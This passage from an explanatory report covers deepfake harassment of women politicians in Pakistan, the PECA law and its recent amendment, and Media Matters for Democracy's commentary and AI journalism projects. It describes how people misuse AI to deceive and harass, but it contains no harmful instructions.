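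Deepfakes can put women in physical danger in Pakistan, where, AFP noted, hundreds of women are killed every year, often by their own families, for supposedly damaging family honour. Even a deepfake that is not explicit can create this risk. In October 2024 AFP debunked a video that appeared to show Meena Majeed, a provincial lawmaker, hugging the male chief minister of Balochistan. A caption on social media called it an insult to Baloch culture.

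The report centred on Azma Bukhari, information minister of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Someone had put her face on the sexualised body of an Indian actor, and the clip spread quickly. Mazhar writes in *When Reality is Manufactured* that an activist from PTI, a rival party, reportedly circulated it and that Bukhari complained to the FIA. She also went to the Lahore High Court, where she attended a hearing in November 2024. She told AFP that in court she had to remind people "again and again" that the video was fake. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled.

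Bukhari wanted a stronger law and better-trained investigators. Her call for training fits with Khan's complaint in 2022 that the FIA was overloaded and poorly trained. The case for a stronger law is harder to assess, because the existing law already covered much of this abuse. Section 21 of PECA, on sexual images, expressly includes putting someone's face on an explicit picture or video. It would probably not cover a faked hug, but PECA's cyberstalking provisions might, since they deal with sharing images without consent in a harmful way.

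The amendment that followed weeks later does not mention deepfakes or AI. It does let anyone harmed by false information ask the new authority to remove it, and the authority must decide within 24 hours. For a woman in Bukhari's position, a quick decision may matter more than a prison sentence. But a politician could use the same procedure against an accurate report by claiming it is false, and the authority would have only a day to work out who was right.

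The AFP interview is Khan's only known public comment on AI. Her author page at Digital Rights Monitor lists no article on the subject.

### MMfD's work on AI

Baig has done most of MMfD's public commentary on AI. He told Mazhar that even an amateur could now produce a convincing fake. He also said that PECA had become "a blunt instrument for censorship" and was "never designed to tackle synthetic media", though the second claim is too sweeping because the law has a provision on superimposed faces. He called for data protection laws, openness about how algorithms make decisions, and independent oversight. In "Verified No More", a 2025 column for Dawn, he argued that Meta had cut back its fact-checking as a deliberate strategy, just as synthetic media was becoming common.

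MMfD also promotes AI as a tool for journalists. In June 2025 it launched Sahafat.AI, named after the Urdu word for journalism, to build AI tools for three Pakistani newsrooms and train their staff to use them. Samaa Digital was the first to join. The tools were to help with research, fact-checking, editorial planning and audience analysis, according to Daily Times' *Media Matters for Democracy Launches ‘Sahafat.AI’* (2025). The launch statement quotes Baig but does not name a separate project leader or mention Khan. MMfD promised impact assessments at a later date. Rehmat and Khattak cite Sahafat.AI as a sign of incremental progress in an industry where AI use is still tentative.

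In August 2025, MMfD and the governance think tank Accountability Lab Pakistan published a report on Pakistan's "disinformation economy". It names no individual author. They argue that platforms profit from falsehoods, that the state suppresses speech in the name of fighting them, and that newsrooms are too poor to check what they publish. One example is a recording that used a clone of Imran Khan's voice to urge his supporters to boycott the 2024 election.

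The report warrants some caution as a source. It repeatedly cites Baig's columns, so its agreement with him is not independent support. It also appears lightly edited, as one sentence still contains the phrase "As your presentation notes".

Its recommendations nevertheless address the gap in Khan's 2022 articles more directly than she did. They include a narrower PECA with judicial oversight, special channels for harassment victims to get platforms to act, and a coalition offering legal aid and a rapid response to gendered disinformation.
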